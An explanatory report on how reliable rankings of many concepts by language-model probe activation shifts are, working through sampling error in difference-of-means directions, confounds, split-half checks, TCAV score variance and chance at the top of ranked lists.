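# How reliable are rankings of many concepts by the shift in their probe activations?

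## What is ranked, and where error enters

A concept ranking is a list of concepts, such as guilt, ambition or calm, ordered by how far a language model's internal activity moved along each one between two conditions. The conditions are usually two versions of one model, for instance a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and the assistant its developer trained from it. Interpretability researchers, who study what neural networks compute internally, use these rankings to find out what training changed without having to guess beforehand where to look. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) ranked 171 emotion concepts this way in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. Every number behind a ranking depends on a sample of texts that define the concept and a sample of prompts on which the shift is measured. Different samples would have given somewhat different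 numbers, and perhaps a different order.

### Activations, directions and readings

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to that vector (*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, 2026), and the vector after a given layer is the token's activation at that layer. In the four base models that Tsatsos (2026) examined in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, each activation contains 3,584 to 5,120 numbers. Researchers often average the activations over a text's tokens to get one vector per text, which is also called an activation.

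Concept rankings depend on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, so that moving an activation along that direction strengthens the concept. To find the direction, researchers write contrastive pairs of matched texts, one that shows the concept and one that does not. In *What are They Thinking?* (2026), Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues had a language model generate such pairs for ambition by imitating the structure of sentences from old books. In one pair, Jake announces "I aim to reach a million followers this year", while Sarah posts "I need the followers to see this". *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses simpler pairs, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", with 100 pairs per concept.

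With $n$ pairs for concept $k$, and with $x^{+}_{k,i}$ and $x^{-}_{k,i}$ for the activations on the two texts of pair $i$, the most common estimate of the direction is

$$v_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(x^{+}_{k,i}-x^{-}_{k,i}\right).$$

This is the difference of means, because averaging the pair differences gives the same vector as subtracting one group's mean from the other's. The main alternative is logistic regression, which fits one weight per coordinate so that the weighted sum of an activation's coordinates best predicts whether the text shows the concept. These weights are the direction.

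A direction becomes a probe when researchers use it to measure other activations. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) scales the direction to length one, written $\hat v_k$, and takes its dot product with the activation. This gives the projection, which is how far the activation extends along the direction. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) instead uses the cosine similarity, which also divides by the activation's length. A cosine of 1 means that the two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. A change at right angles to the direction that lengthens the activation leaves the projection the same but pulls the cosine towards zero, so the two measures can produce different rankings from the same activations.

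### The pipeline, with three concepts

The evaluation prompts are a separate set of $m$ texts. Let $a_j$ be the activation on prompt $j$ in the first condition and $b_j$ the activation on the same prompt in the second. The activation shift of concept $k$ is the change in its probe's mean reading:

$$s_k=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(b_j-a_j\right)\cdot\hat v_k .$$

Researchers choose $K$ concepts, write $n$ pairs for each, and estimate $K$ directions. They then read all $K$ probes on the $m$ evaluation prompts in both conditions, subtract one condition's readings from the other's, and sort the concepts by the difference.

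Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and we ranked three concepts, calm, guilt and envy, using two pairs of texts per concept and two evaluation prompts. The texts that show calm have activations (4, 2) and (6, 2), with mean (5, 2). Their matched texts have activations (2, 1) and (2, 3), with mean (2, 2). The difference between the means is (3, 0), and scaling it to unit length gives the direction (1, 0). For guilt, the two pair differences are (1, 2) and (−1, 2). Their mean is (0, 2), so the direction is (0, 1). For envy, the pair differences are (−1, 5) and (7, 3). Their mean is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8).

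In the evaluation, the activation on the first prompt moves from (1, 0) to (1.5, 0.5) between the two conditions, and the activation on the second moves from (3, 2) to (1.5, 3.5). The mean activation moves from (2, 1) to (1.5, 2).

| Concept | Direction | Mean reading before | Mean reading after | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 2.0 | +1.0 |
| Envy | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.0 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
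| Calm | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

All three shifts are projections of one vector, the mean change (−0.5, 1.0). The same is true for any $K$, so a list of 500 projection shifts is 500 projections of a single vector. Concepts with similar directions therefore get similar shifts, and here envy rises only because its direction overlaps with guilt's (cosine 0.8).

The procedure also reads both conditions with the same directions. This assumes that the vectors keep their meaning through training, as Sofroniew and colleagues state. Tsatsos tested a similar assumption with a probe for unsafe requests, and found that the direction separating unsafe from safe prompts turned by 17° to 35° between a base model and its successors. The old probe still sorted prompts about as well as before. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one, changed by −0.011 to +0.027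 on the main test set. This supports reusing the probe for classification but only partly supports reusing directions for a ranking, because AUC depends on the order of prompts within one model. If training had raised every prompt's reading by the same amount, the AUC would not have changed, but the activation shift would have recorded the rise.

### Four sources of error

**Too few contrastive examples.** If the researcher in the toy case had written only the first envy pair, the direction would have come from (−1, 5) and the shift would have been +1.08, which puts envy above guilt. With only the second pair, the shift would have been −0.07, close to zero. Real pairs also differ in more than the intended concept. Jake and Sarah differ in ambition, but also in name, gender, and whether they announce or post. Each pair difference includes all of these, but the accidental parts tend to cancel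 over many pairs. This error therefore falls as $n$ grows, at a rate that depends on how much the pair differences scatter. Adding evaluation prompts does not reduce it.

The number of examples used to derive each concept direction varies widely. The 24 directions in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) come from about 3 to 8 sentences each. Wu and colleagues used 72 positive and 72 negative examples for each of 500 concepts, and Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLexSteer*, kept about 130 of 500 generated pairs for each pair of words they contrasted. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes 58 concepts with 64 passage pairs each. The researchers dropped one concept, xylophones, because adding its vector did not make the model talk about xylophones. Few pipelines include such a check, and without it a failed direction stays in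 the list and gets a rank like any other.

**Too few evaluation prompts.** On the first prompt, envy ranks first with +0.7, and guilt and calm tie at +0.5. On the second, guilt ranks first with +1.5, and calm shifts by −1.5. This instability is usually measured by the standard error, which estimates how much a mean would vary from sample to sample. *Biostatistics as a Tool for Medical Research* gives the formula as the standard deviation of the single values divided by the square root of their number, $m$. Averaged over both prompts, guilt shifts by 1.0 with a standard error of 0.5, envy by 0.5 with a standard error of 0.2, and calm by −0.5 with a standard error of 1.0. Using four times as many prompts halves the standard error.

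This standard error comes only from the evaluation prompts and treats the directions as fixed, so it leaves out the first problem entirely. With 200 prompts of the same scatter, the standard error for envy would drop to about 0.02, and a reader might take the shift to be almost exactly 0.50, although two new pairs could still move the shift by several tenths.

A large $m$ also helps little if the prompts are of the wrong kind. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), fine-tuning moved activations roughly 3 to 5 times as far on prompts from the fine-tuning domain as on neutral ones. Rankings on neutral and in-domain prompts are based on different shifts, and increasing $m$ does not make them converge.

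**Confounds in the examples.** If every ambitious character in the pairs were a man and every unambitious one a woman, adding more pairs would not cancel out gender. The estimate would become stable, but it would be a mixture of ambition and gender. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) introduced this kind of confound deliberately. It used two example sets for ten concepts, one with a natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic cluster. In the skewed set, the direction from the concept's mean (measured against the mean of all the concepts' means) had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction. Adding this vector to the model's activations to make it express the concept scored 0.306, compared with 0.565 for the vector from the natural set. Sample size cannot explain the drop, because both sets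 had the same number of examples.

Confounds are easy to miss because a confounded probe can classify well. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained an ordinary probe on an image model for each of 148 object concepts. They then collected the images each probe flagged wrongly and trained a second probe on those images as if they showed the concept. The second probe was trained without any real examples of its concept, yet it reached 74% accuracy on average, against 81% for the ordinary one. Larger training sets helped the logistic-regression probes, but difference-of-means probes did not become more accurate between 10 and 250 examples. The researchers attributed this to averaging, because a misleading feature that appears in 99 of 100 positive examples dominates the mean, whatever the hundredth looks like. Object concepts with typical backgrounds may be an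 unusually bad case, but Tsatsos found something similar in text, where probes for unsafe requests flagged 29% to 42% of prompts that only sounded harmful.

Sometimes the confound follows from the arithmetic of the difference of means. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) considers the case where researchers contrast a model's correct answers with its mistakes. If the mistakes fall mostly in one answer class, the difference of means is close to the difference between the two answer labels, so the direction largely represents a preference for one label rather than the intended concept. Increasing $n$ or $m$ doesn't help with any of these confounds, but better pairs and methods that remove a known nuisance direction do.

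**Selection from many concepts.** Suppose a researcher ranks 100 concepts, none of which has truly moved. Each measured shift is then pure error, and sorting puts the largest upward error at the top of the list, where it will look like a finding. Larger samples make the errors smaller, but sorting still selects the largest ones. The problem grows with the number of concepts, $K$, because each added concept is another chance for a large error, yet the purpose of the list is to cover many concepts.

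### Three claims that a ranking may carry

A published list of top concepts tends to invite three readings at once, and they need different amounts of evidence.

The weakest claim is that a concept shifted at all. The usual test compares the shift with zero and gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the true shift were zero. In the toy case, guilt's shift is 2 standard errors from zero and envy's is 2.5. With only two prompts, the standard t-test gives p-values of about 0.30 and 0.24, so neither would count as evidence of a shift at the customary threshold of 0.05. Envy has the smaller p-value despite its smaller shift because its readings scatter less, so ranking by p-value gives a different order from ranking by size. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies of how people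 read such statistics, lists the belief that a statistically significant effect must be large among the common errors.

Testing whether a shift differs from zero may also be too easy a standard. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compares 24 fine-tuned versions of one base model, each trained towards a different trait. For each version, the researchers computed the mean change in activation over 50 neutral prompts, the same vector used to calculate the shifts in a ranking. A component common to all 24 versions made up about half of each vector's length. Any concept whose direction points partly along that component will show a real, repeatable shift after almost any of these fine-tunings, so the shift will be little evidence of what a particular version was trained towards.

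A stronger reading is that one concept shifted more than another, which requires testing the difference between their shifts. Guilt shifted 0.2 less than envy on the first prompt and 1.2 more on the second, so the mean difference is 0.5 with a standard error of 0.7. The table puts guilt first, but the data barely favour that order. Such comparisons also assume a common scale. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, so half a unit may be a large shift for one concept and ordinary variation for another.

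The strongest reading is that a concept belongs among the top few. For ten concepts out of 100, this means that each of the ten truly shifted more than each of the other ninety, which involves 900 comparisons. Whether a concept belongs in the top ten also depends on which others are in the study, because adding concepts can push it out without changing its measured shift. If thirty concepts shifted by nearly the same amount, the evidence that each of them shifted could be overwhelming, but chance would still mostly determine which ten of them head the list.

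## Theory: how fast an estimated direction stabilises

Researchers can calculate how fast a difference-of-means concept direction stabilises as they add contrastive pairs. The rate depends on the scatter of the pair differences relative to the length of their mean. This ratio varies so much between concepts that 100 pairs can be plenty for one concept and leave another's direction mostly noise.

### The accuracy of a difference of means

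Write the activation difference of pair $i$ as $d_i=\delta+\varepsilon_i$. The vector $\delta$ is the true mean difference, the one that unlimited pairs of the same kind would give. The vector $\varepsilon_i$ is the accidental part, which averages to zero over many pairs. Adding up the variances of all its coordinates gives its total variance, which equals its average squared length. The noise ratio divides this by the squared length of the true mean:

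$$R=\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert\varepsilon_i\rVert^2}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}.$$

The noise in a single pair is typically 5.5 times as long as the true difference when $R=30$, and 22 times as long when $R=500$.

Averaging $n$ independent pairs leaves $\delta$ alone and divides the total variance of the noise by $n$. The estimate $v$ is therefore $\delta$ plus a noise vector whose squared length is about $R\lVert\delta\rVert^2/n$. Activations have thousands of coordinates, and in so many dimensions a random vector lies almost at right angles to any given one. Pythagoras' theorem then puts the squared length of $v$ at about $\lVert\delta\rVert^2(1+R/n)$. Only the $\delta$ part points the right way, so the direction accuracy, which is the cosine between $v$ and $\delta$, satisfies

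$$\cos^2(v,\delta)\approx\frac{1}{1+R/n}.$$

An accuracy of $c$ requires about $n=Rc^2/(1-c^2)$ pairs. The table applies this formula to a strong concept with $R=30$ and a weak one with $R=500$. Both values of $R$ are illustrative, and the sample sizes were calculated here, not measured on a model.

| Target accuracy | Pairs needed | Strong concept (R = 30) | Weak concept (R = 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
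| 0.90 | 4.3R | 128 | 2,130 |
| 0.95 | 9.3R | 278 | 4,630 |
| 0.99 | 49R | 1,480 | 24,600 |

When $n$ equals $R$, the accuracy is 0.71. Raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 takes more than five times as many pairs and still leaves the direction 8° off.

The formula also covers unpaired examples. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) derives the covariance of the difference between the means of two independent groups, which is the sum of the groups' covariances, each divided by that group's number of examples. With $n$ examples in each group, the numerator of $R$ becomes the sum of the two groups' total variances. Matched pairs usually give a more accurate direction, because whatever the two texts share, such as a plot, tends to cancel in the difference and drop out of $R$. With Wu and colleagues' 72 examples per side, the strong concept would have an accuracy of 0.84 and the weak one 0.35,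 so giving every concept the same $n$ produces probes of very unequal accuracy.

The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. A language model that writes hundreds of pairs for one concept tends to reuse plots and phrases, so the pairs carry less information than the same number of independent pairs would. If there are four pairs on each topic, and the noise of two pairs on the same topic has a correlation of 0.3, the usual correction for clustered samples gives 100 pairs an effective sample size of about 53.

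It also assumes that the noise spreads over many dimensions. If the noise for the weak concept with 100 pairs is spread evenly over 4,000 coordinates, the noise in the estimate is 2.2 times as long as $\delta$, but its component along $\delta$ is typically only 4% as long as $\delta$. If most of the noise lay in a few directions, for example because the topics vary a lot, it could by chance line up with $\delta$ or against it. The accuracy would then differ noticeably from one sample of pairs to the next.

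The same case shows why good classification is poor evidence of an accurate direction. With 100 pairs, the weak concept's estimated direction has an accuracy of only 0.41. But along any single direction, the noise in a new pair has a standard deviation of 0.35 times the length of $\delta$. If that noise is normally distributed, the probe puts about 88% of new pairs in the right order, so a researcher who checked only this figure would probably keep the probe.

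### Checking a direction by splitting its pairs

Nobody knows $\delta$, but researchers can compare two estimates of it. Split the pairs at random into two halves of $h$ pairs and compute a direction from each. The two directions share $\delta$, while their noise vectors are independent and so nearly at right angles to each other. Their dot product is therefore about $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$, and each has a squared length of about $\lVert\delta\rVert^2(1+R/h)$. Dividing gives the cosine between them, $r$:

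$$r\approx\frac{1}{1+R/h}.$$

This is the squared accuracy of a direction from $h$ pairs, so $R\approx h(1-r)/r$, and the direction from all $2h$ pairs has an accuracy of about $\sqrt{2r/(1+r)}$.

Suppose a researcher has 100 pairs for ambition, and the halves agree at 0.60. The accuracy is higher than this agreement: about 0.77 for each half and 0.87 for the full set. The noise ratio is about 33, so an accuracy of 0.95 would take roughly 310 pairs.

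The fraction $2r/(1+r)$ is the Spearman–Brown correction, which psychologists use to estimate the reliability of a whole test from the agreement between its halves. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) apply it to concept directions in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, though they warn that its assumptions may not hold there. Each of their pairs contains a pleased and an annoyed message about the same topic, in English, Hausa or Yoruba. For each of four models, they repeatedly split 15 topics into groups of seven and eight, which gives 28 and 32 pairs. Using final-token activations, the agreement between the halves was 0.74 to 0.87 in English and 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba. The formula then gives an $R$ of about 4 to 11 in English and 45 to 270 in Yoruba, so the same contrast can be strong or weak depending on the language of the texts.

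The lowest Yoruba value has a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.30, which is compatible with any $R$ above about 70. A low agreement shows that a direction is bad but gives little information about how bad it is. At the same layer, a logistic-regression probe still classified 62.5% of the Yoruba messages correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) compared independently estimated directions for 1,036 concepts, which allows a further check of the formula on a larger set. The typical agreements at 8 and at 128 stories per side both imply an $R$ of about 9 to 13. Two halves of 500 stories agreed at 0.994 to 0.995, higher than the 0.98 that this $R$ predicts, possibly because large halves contain nearly the same mix of languages, genres and story setups.

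The halves must not share sources. Said and colleagues kept all four pairs on a topic in the same half, because a topic shared between halves would itself make the directions agree. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) tested emotion directions from recordings of ten speakers and found that about a third of the apparent similarity between two emotions came from the speakers they had in common. With different speakers in each half, the two anger directions had a similarity of 0.65, and anger and surprise had a similarity of 0.60, so a list that ranked both emotions would be close to ranking the same direction twice.

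Noise can also make related concepts look distinct. The observed cosine between two independently estimated directions is roughly the true cosine multiplied by both accuracies. If guilt and envy had a true cosine of 0.8 and each direction had an accuracy of 0.7, the observed cosine would be about 0.39. For this reason, *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) compares the cosine between two directions with the agreement between estimates of each direction from separate halves of its data, rather than with 1.

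Other ways of checking a direction tend to overstate its accuracy. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares directions from 15 to 150 pairs with a reference direction from 500 pairs. Those 500 include the smaller sample, so the two directions share some noise as well as $\delta$. By the same algebra, their cosine is the accuracy of the smaller sample divided by that of the reference. For the weak concept, the cosine at 150 pairs would be 0.68, when the true accuracy is 0.48.

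Computing $R$ directly from the pair differences has a similar problem, because the estimated mean is longer than $\delta$. With 100 pairs of the weak concept, the estimated mean's squared length is six times too large, so the estimate of $R$ is 83 instead of 500. Subtracting the estimated noise variance divided by $n$ corrects the squared length on average.

### The 1/N result for classifier weights

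A difference of means is easy to analyse because it is an average. The weights of a classifier are not an average, but in the limit they stabilise at the same rate. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) proved this in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*. "Concept activation vector" is a name for a concept direction that comes from research on image models. To get such a vector, researchers usually train a linear classifier to separate examples of a concept, such as striped textures, from random reference examples. Wenkmann and Garreau hold the concept examples fixed and let the number of reference examples, $N$, grow. This matches common practice, since labelled examples are scarce and random images are easy to get. In Broden, a widely used image dataset, a typical concept has about 50 examples.

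For logistic regression, let $\beta_N$ be the fitted weights and $\beta_\infty$ the weights that they approach as $N$ grows. The theorem is

$$\sqrt{N}\,(\beta_N-\beta_\infty)\;\to\;\mathcal{N}(0,\Sigma).$$

For large $N$, the error in the weights is therefore approximately normally distributed, and its typical length shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$. Under a further technical condition, its total variance falls as $1/N$.

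The proof uses the fact that the gradient of the classifier's objective is zero at the fitted weights. At $\beta_\infty$ the gradient is slightly off zero because it is a sum over the particular examples drawn, and by the central limit theorem this deviation is roughly normal. Close to $\beta_\infty$ the gradient changes almost linearly with the weights, so the step from $\beta_\infty$ to the fitted weights is almost a linear function of the deviation and is also roughly normal. The theorem requires the reference activations to surround the mean of the concept examples and to have few extreme values. It also assumes, without proof, that the weights converge to a limit.

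Wenkmann and Garreau prove the same kind of limit for a linear support vector machine, a classifier that penalises examples on the wrong side of its boundary or too close to it. They also prove an upper bound that falls as $1/N$ for support vector machines with curved boundaries. The total variance of the difference of means is exactly that of a single reference example divided by $N$, so no limit is needed.

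The experiments support the $1/N$ rule best for the difference of means. At each value of $N$ tested, from 10 to 300, the researchers computed 50 vectors, each from a fresh set of reference examples, and they fitted the curve $a/N+b$ to the vectors' total variance. In one layer of a text classifier, the constant $b$ was practically zero for the difference of means, but it was 0.121 for logistic regression (with $a=4.02$) and 0.215 for the support vector machine (with $a=2.69$). At $N=300$, $b$ makes up about 90% of the fitted variance for logistic regression and 96% for the support vector machine. The theorems describe the limit as $N$ grows, and 300 examples may be too few to approach it. The variance also depended on the layer and on how the researchers scaled the activations, so a sample size that is large enough for one model may not be enough for another.

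Said and colleagues also found that the difference of means gave more reproducible directions than logistic regression in all 23 combinations of model, language and way of reading the activation that they could compare. For the smallest Gemma 4 model in English, using the final token, agreement was 0.86 for the difference of means and 0.52 for logistic regression. However, they had chosen layers that suited the difference of means, which biases the comparison in its favour.

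Holding the concept examples fixed leaves out the error from sampling them. In Schnoor and colleagues' covariance formula, unlimited reference examples remove only the reference group's term and leave the concept group's term unchanged. If both groups scatter equally and a researcher starts with 50 examples of each, even unlimited reference examples would only halve the total variance. With unlimited reference examples, the weights in logistic regression depend on the concept examples only through their number and their mean, so the sampling error in that mean still affects the weights. In Wenkmann and Garreau's additional experiments, the variance also generally fell as the number of concept examples grew.

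The way to make a concept ranking more reliable is therefore to add complete pairs of concept and reference texts. Repeating an analysis with new reference texts but the same concept texts would make its directions look more stable than they are. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) show in *Concept activation vectors* that the vector can also depend strongly on the choice of reference texts, which is rather arbitrary.

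### Why a score can stay unstable when its direction is stable

Many researchers use concept activation vectors to compute a score called TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. It can measure, for example, whether stripes matter when an image classifier recognises zebras. For each zebra image, the method computes how fast the model's output for "zebra" rises as the activation moves along the vector for stripes. This rate is called the sensitivity, and the TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which it is positive. A score near 1 suggests that stripes increase the "zebra" output, and 0.5 suggests no consistent influence.

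The sensitivity is the dot product of a gradient with the concept vector. It is linear in the vector, so its variance also falls as $1/N$. The variance of the share of positive signs need not fall this way. If an image's sensitivity would be exactly zero with a perfect vector, its estimated sensitivity approaches zero as $N$ grows but is still positive about half the time. Whether the sign is positive therefore has a variance of about 1/4, however accurate the vector is. Averaging over many such images may help little, because they all use the same vector and their signs can flip together. Wenkmann and Garreau give the example of a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, which would lead to different conclusions about the concept.

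The sign of an estimated sensitivity keeps flipping forever only if the true sensitivity is exactly zero. If it is near zero, the sign settles slowly. For example, if the true sensitivity is a hundredth of the standard deviation that a single example contributes, it takes about 40,000 examples for the estimate to have the right sign 98% of the time. How unstable a score is in practice depends on how many images have sensitivities near zero, so results differ between experiments. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the score stayed roughly constant in most of their settings. In Schnoor and colleagues' experiment with bird photographs, the variance fell as the number of examples rose from 40 to 400, though more slowly than $1/N$.

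To reduce the score's variance, Wenkmann and Garreau split the available reference examples into $s$ subsets, train one vector on each, and average the $s$ scores. The variance of this mean falls roughly as $1/s$. When they divided 2,000 random images into more and more subsets, the mean score became steadily more stable. They recommend several runs of modest size for a stable score, and one run with as many examples as possible for a stable direction. The scores from separate runs can also be used in TCAV's usual significance test.

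Schnoor and colleagues object that splitting makes every vector noisier. Noisier vectors give more sensitivities the wrong sign, which pulls the average towards 0.5 and makes influential concepts look more neutral than they are. They prefer to train one vector on all the examples and to replace the yes-or-no vote with a smooth function of the sensitivity that rises from 0 to 1. An image with a sensitivity near zero then counts as about half a vote. They propose two slopes for this function. One gives the same expected score as averaging over $s$ runs. The other makes each image's value the probability that its true sensitivity is positive, given the estimate and no prior knowledge.

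The table compares the methods for a single image with five subsets. Its numbers were calculated for this report from Schnoor and colleagues' formulas, which assume normally distributed errors.

| Score | Expected value if the true sensitivity is two standard errors above zero | Variance if the true sensitivity is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Signs, one vector | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| Signs, average of five vectors | 0.81 | 0.05 |
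| Smooth, matched to the average | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Smooth, calibrated | 0.92 | 0.08 |

If a researcher accepts the bias that averaging brings, the matched smooth score is a better choice than the average. Schnoor and colleagues prove that its variance is never larger than the average's, given normal errors and a known covariance. In practice the covariance has to be estimated from the data, but this score still had the lowest variance of the four in the bird experiment, which covered ten attributes and ten species. The calibrated score helps less because its steepness increases with the sample size, so for an image with zero sensitivity the variance stays at 1/12 however many examples are used to estimate the vector.

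The dispute matters less for ranking concepts, since each smooth score in the bird experiment ranked them almost exactly as the corresponding sign-based score did. The two papers also agree that the direction should be estimated from every available example.

### What follows for activation shifts

An activation shift involves no counting of signs. As a projection of the mean activation change, $\Delta$, it is linear in the unit-length direction and settles as the direction does. A direction with accuracy $c$ consists of a part along the true direction and a part along some unit vector $u$ at right angles to it. This gives

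$$s\approx c\,s^{*}+\sqrt{1-c^2}\;\Delta\cdot u,$$

where $s^{*}$ is the shift along the true direction. The first term understates the true shift. With 100 pairs, the strong concept keeps 88% of its shift and the weak one only 41%. The second term is an error that has nothing to do with the concept. It grows with the overall change in activations, and it can carry a weak probe to either end of a ranking.

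Splitting the pairs into batches does not help here. Dividing the strong concept's 100 pairs into five batches of 20 and averaging the five shifts would keep 63% of the true shift instead of 88%, and the random error would shrink in the same proportion.

Using a threshold brings back the problem with TCAV. If a report labels each concept "up" or "down", or publishes only the ten largest shifts, a small difference near the cut-off can change a concept's label or whether it is listed. Adding more pairs fixes this slowly for concepts close to the cut-off, and never for a concept exactly on it.

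## Theory: how noisy probes reach the extremes of a ranking

An activation shift combines an estimate of the concept direction with an estimate of the change in activations. All evaluation prompts share the same error in the direction, but each adds its own noise.

### The variance of an estimated shift

Write the estimated direction, before scaling, as $v=\delta+e$, where $e$ is the error left after averaging $n$ pairs. Write the measured mean change as $\hat\Delta=\Delta+g$, where $\Delta$ is the change that unlimited prompts would give and $g$ is the error left after averaging $m$ of them. Their dot product is

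$$v\cdot\hat\Delta=\delta\cdot\Delta+\delta\cdot g+e\cdot\Delta+e\cdot g .$$

The researcher wants $\delta\cdot\Delta$. In $\delta\cdot g$, the correct direction picks up noise from the prompts. In $e\cdot\Delta$, the wrong part of the direction picks up a real change that has nothing to do with the concept. In $e\cdot g$, noise meets noise. If the pairs and the prompts are independent samples, all three error terms average to zero and are uncorrelated, so their variances add. Suppose the noise spreads evenly over $D$ coordinates, with variance $\sigma_d^2$ per coordinate for one pair difference and $\sigma_c^2$ for the change on one prompt. Then

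$$\mathrm{Var}(v\cdot\hat\Delta)=\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2\sigma_c^2}{m}+\frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\sigma_d^2}{n}+\frac{D\,\sigma_d^2\sigma_c^2}{nm}.$$

This is a known result about inner products of noisy vectors. Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam (2016), in *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances*, derived it for brain imaging, where researchers multiply activity patterns from separate scanning runs. In 10,000 simulated experiments, a test based on their variance formula gave false positives 4.97% of the time at a threshold of 5%. When the formula ignored correlated noise between neighbouring points in the brain, the real variance was larger than predicted. Coordinates of activations are correlated too, so the even-spread formula can underestimate the variance.

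The probes have to be read on different texts from the ones that defined them. Otherwise $e$ and $g$ become correlated, and $e\cdot g$ no longer averages to zero. In an extreme case described by Diedrichsen and colleagues, the squared distance between two identical patterns comes out positive when it is computed from a single set of noisy estimates, because the noise is multiplied by itself.

### Why more prompts cannot remove direction error

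Only the middle term, $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\sigma_d^2/n$, is free of $m$. It stays the same whether the researcher uses 200 prompts or 2 million.

The usual standard error also leaves out the middle term of the formula, because that term shifts all the readings by the same amount and the standard error measures only the scatter between prompts. On average, the square of the standard error equals the sum of the first and third terms.

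The table below uses the weak concept from before, with 4,000 coordinates and a noise ratio of 500. In this example, $\delta$ and $\Delta$ each have length 1 and are at right angles, so activations changed but the concept's true shift is zero. The change on a single prompt has a total noise variance of 100. The last column is the share of studies in which a test at the 0.05 threshold would report a shift.

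| Pairs | Prompts | True standard deviation of the shift | Usual standard error | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 0.045 | 0.027 | 23% |
| 100 | 2,000 | 0.036 | 0.009 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.018 | 0.014 | 13% |

Using ten times as many prompts barely reduces the real error but shrinks the reported error to a third, so false positives nearly triple. As $m$ grows without limit, the false positive rate approaches 100%. Each time, the test correctly detects that activations moved along the estimated direction, but it is a mistake to call that direction "guilt".

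Neuroscientists have made the same mistake with stimuli. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, compare two possible titles for one experiment. In one title, a brain region responds more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the other, it responds more to nouns than to verbs. The standard analysis supports only the claim about these six words, because it treats the words as fixed. Westfall and colleagues reanalysed existing datasets with a model that let responses vary from stimulus to stimulus, and found that the standard test statistics were inflated by 50% to 200% in most of the datasets.

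Participants in those studies correspond to evaluation prompts, and stimuli correspond to contrastive pairs. In simulations with moderate variation between stimuli, the corrected effect in standard-error units was 17% smaller than the uncorrected one with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, but 67% smaller with 64 participants and 16 stimuli. A concept ranking with thousands of prompts and a few dozen pairs per concept resembles the second design.

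Economists meet the problem when they use a variable that an earlier model produced. According to *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning* (2024), when the generated values all depend on one common parameter from the first stage, the variance of the final estimate increases but its centre does not change. Raw projection shifts fit this description because they all depend on the same direction. According to Escanciano and Puerta-Cuartas (2026), in *Locally Robust Inference with Outcomes Predicted by Machine Learning*, using separate data for the second stage makes the predictions out-of-sample but does not by itself remove the effect of first-stage error on a parameter that depends on the prediction function. In their simulations, confidence intervals covered the true value far less often than their nominal rate when the analysis treated generated outcomes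 as observed.

TCAV's usual significance test, which Wenkmann and Garreau describe, accounts for only part of this error because its runs use different random examples but the same concept examples.

### How chance fills the top of a list

Suppose a researcher ranks 171 concepts, as Sofroniew and colleagues did, and none of the concepts has truly shifted. Assume for now that the estimates have the same standard error and independent, normally distributed errors. Each estimate divided by the standard error is then a draw from the standard normal distribution, and the top-ranked concept has the largest of the 171 draws.

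The expected value of the largest of $K$ draws is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max]=K\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{K-1}\,dx .$$

Here $\varphi(x)$ is the density of one draw at $x$, and $\Phi(x)^{K-1}$ is the probability that the other $K-1$ draws all fall below $x$. The factor $K$ appears because any of the draws could be the largest. The integral is a special case of the one Royston (1982) uses to compute the expected $r$th largest of $n$ draws. Harter (1961), in *Expected values of normal order statistics*, tabulated such values by numerical integration. The expected maximum grows slowly with $K$, as the table shows.

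| Concepts, none truly shifted | Expected largest shift, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 171 | 2.69 |
| 500 | 3.04 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

So the top concept of 171 is expected to be about 2.7 standard errors above zero, and the bottom one equally far below. Tested alone, a shift of that size has a p-value of about 0.007. The tenth concept is expected to be about 1.6 standard errors above zero. The list also seems to have a clear winner, because the expected gap between first and second place is about 0.34 standard errors, compared with only about 0.015 between neighbours in the middle of the list.

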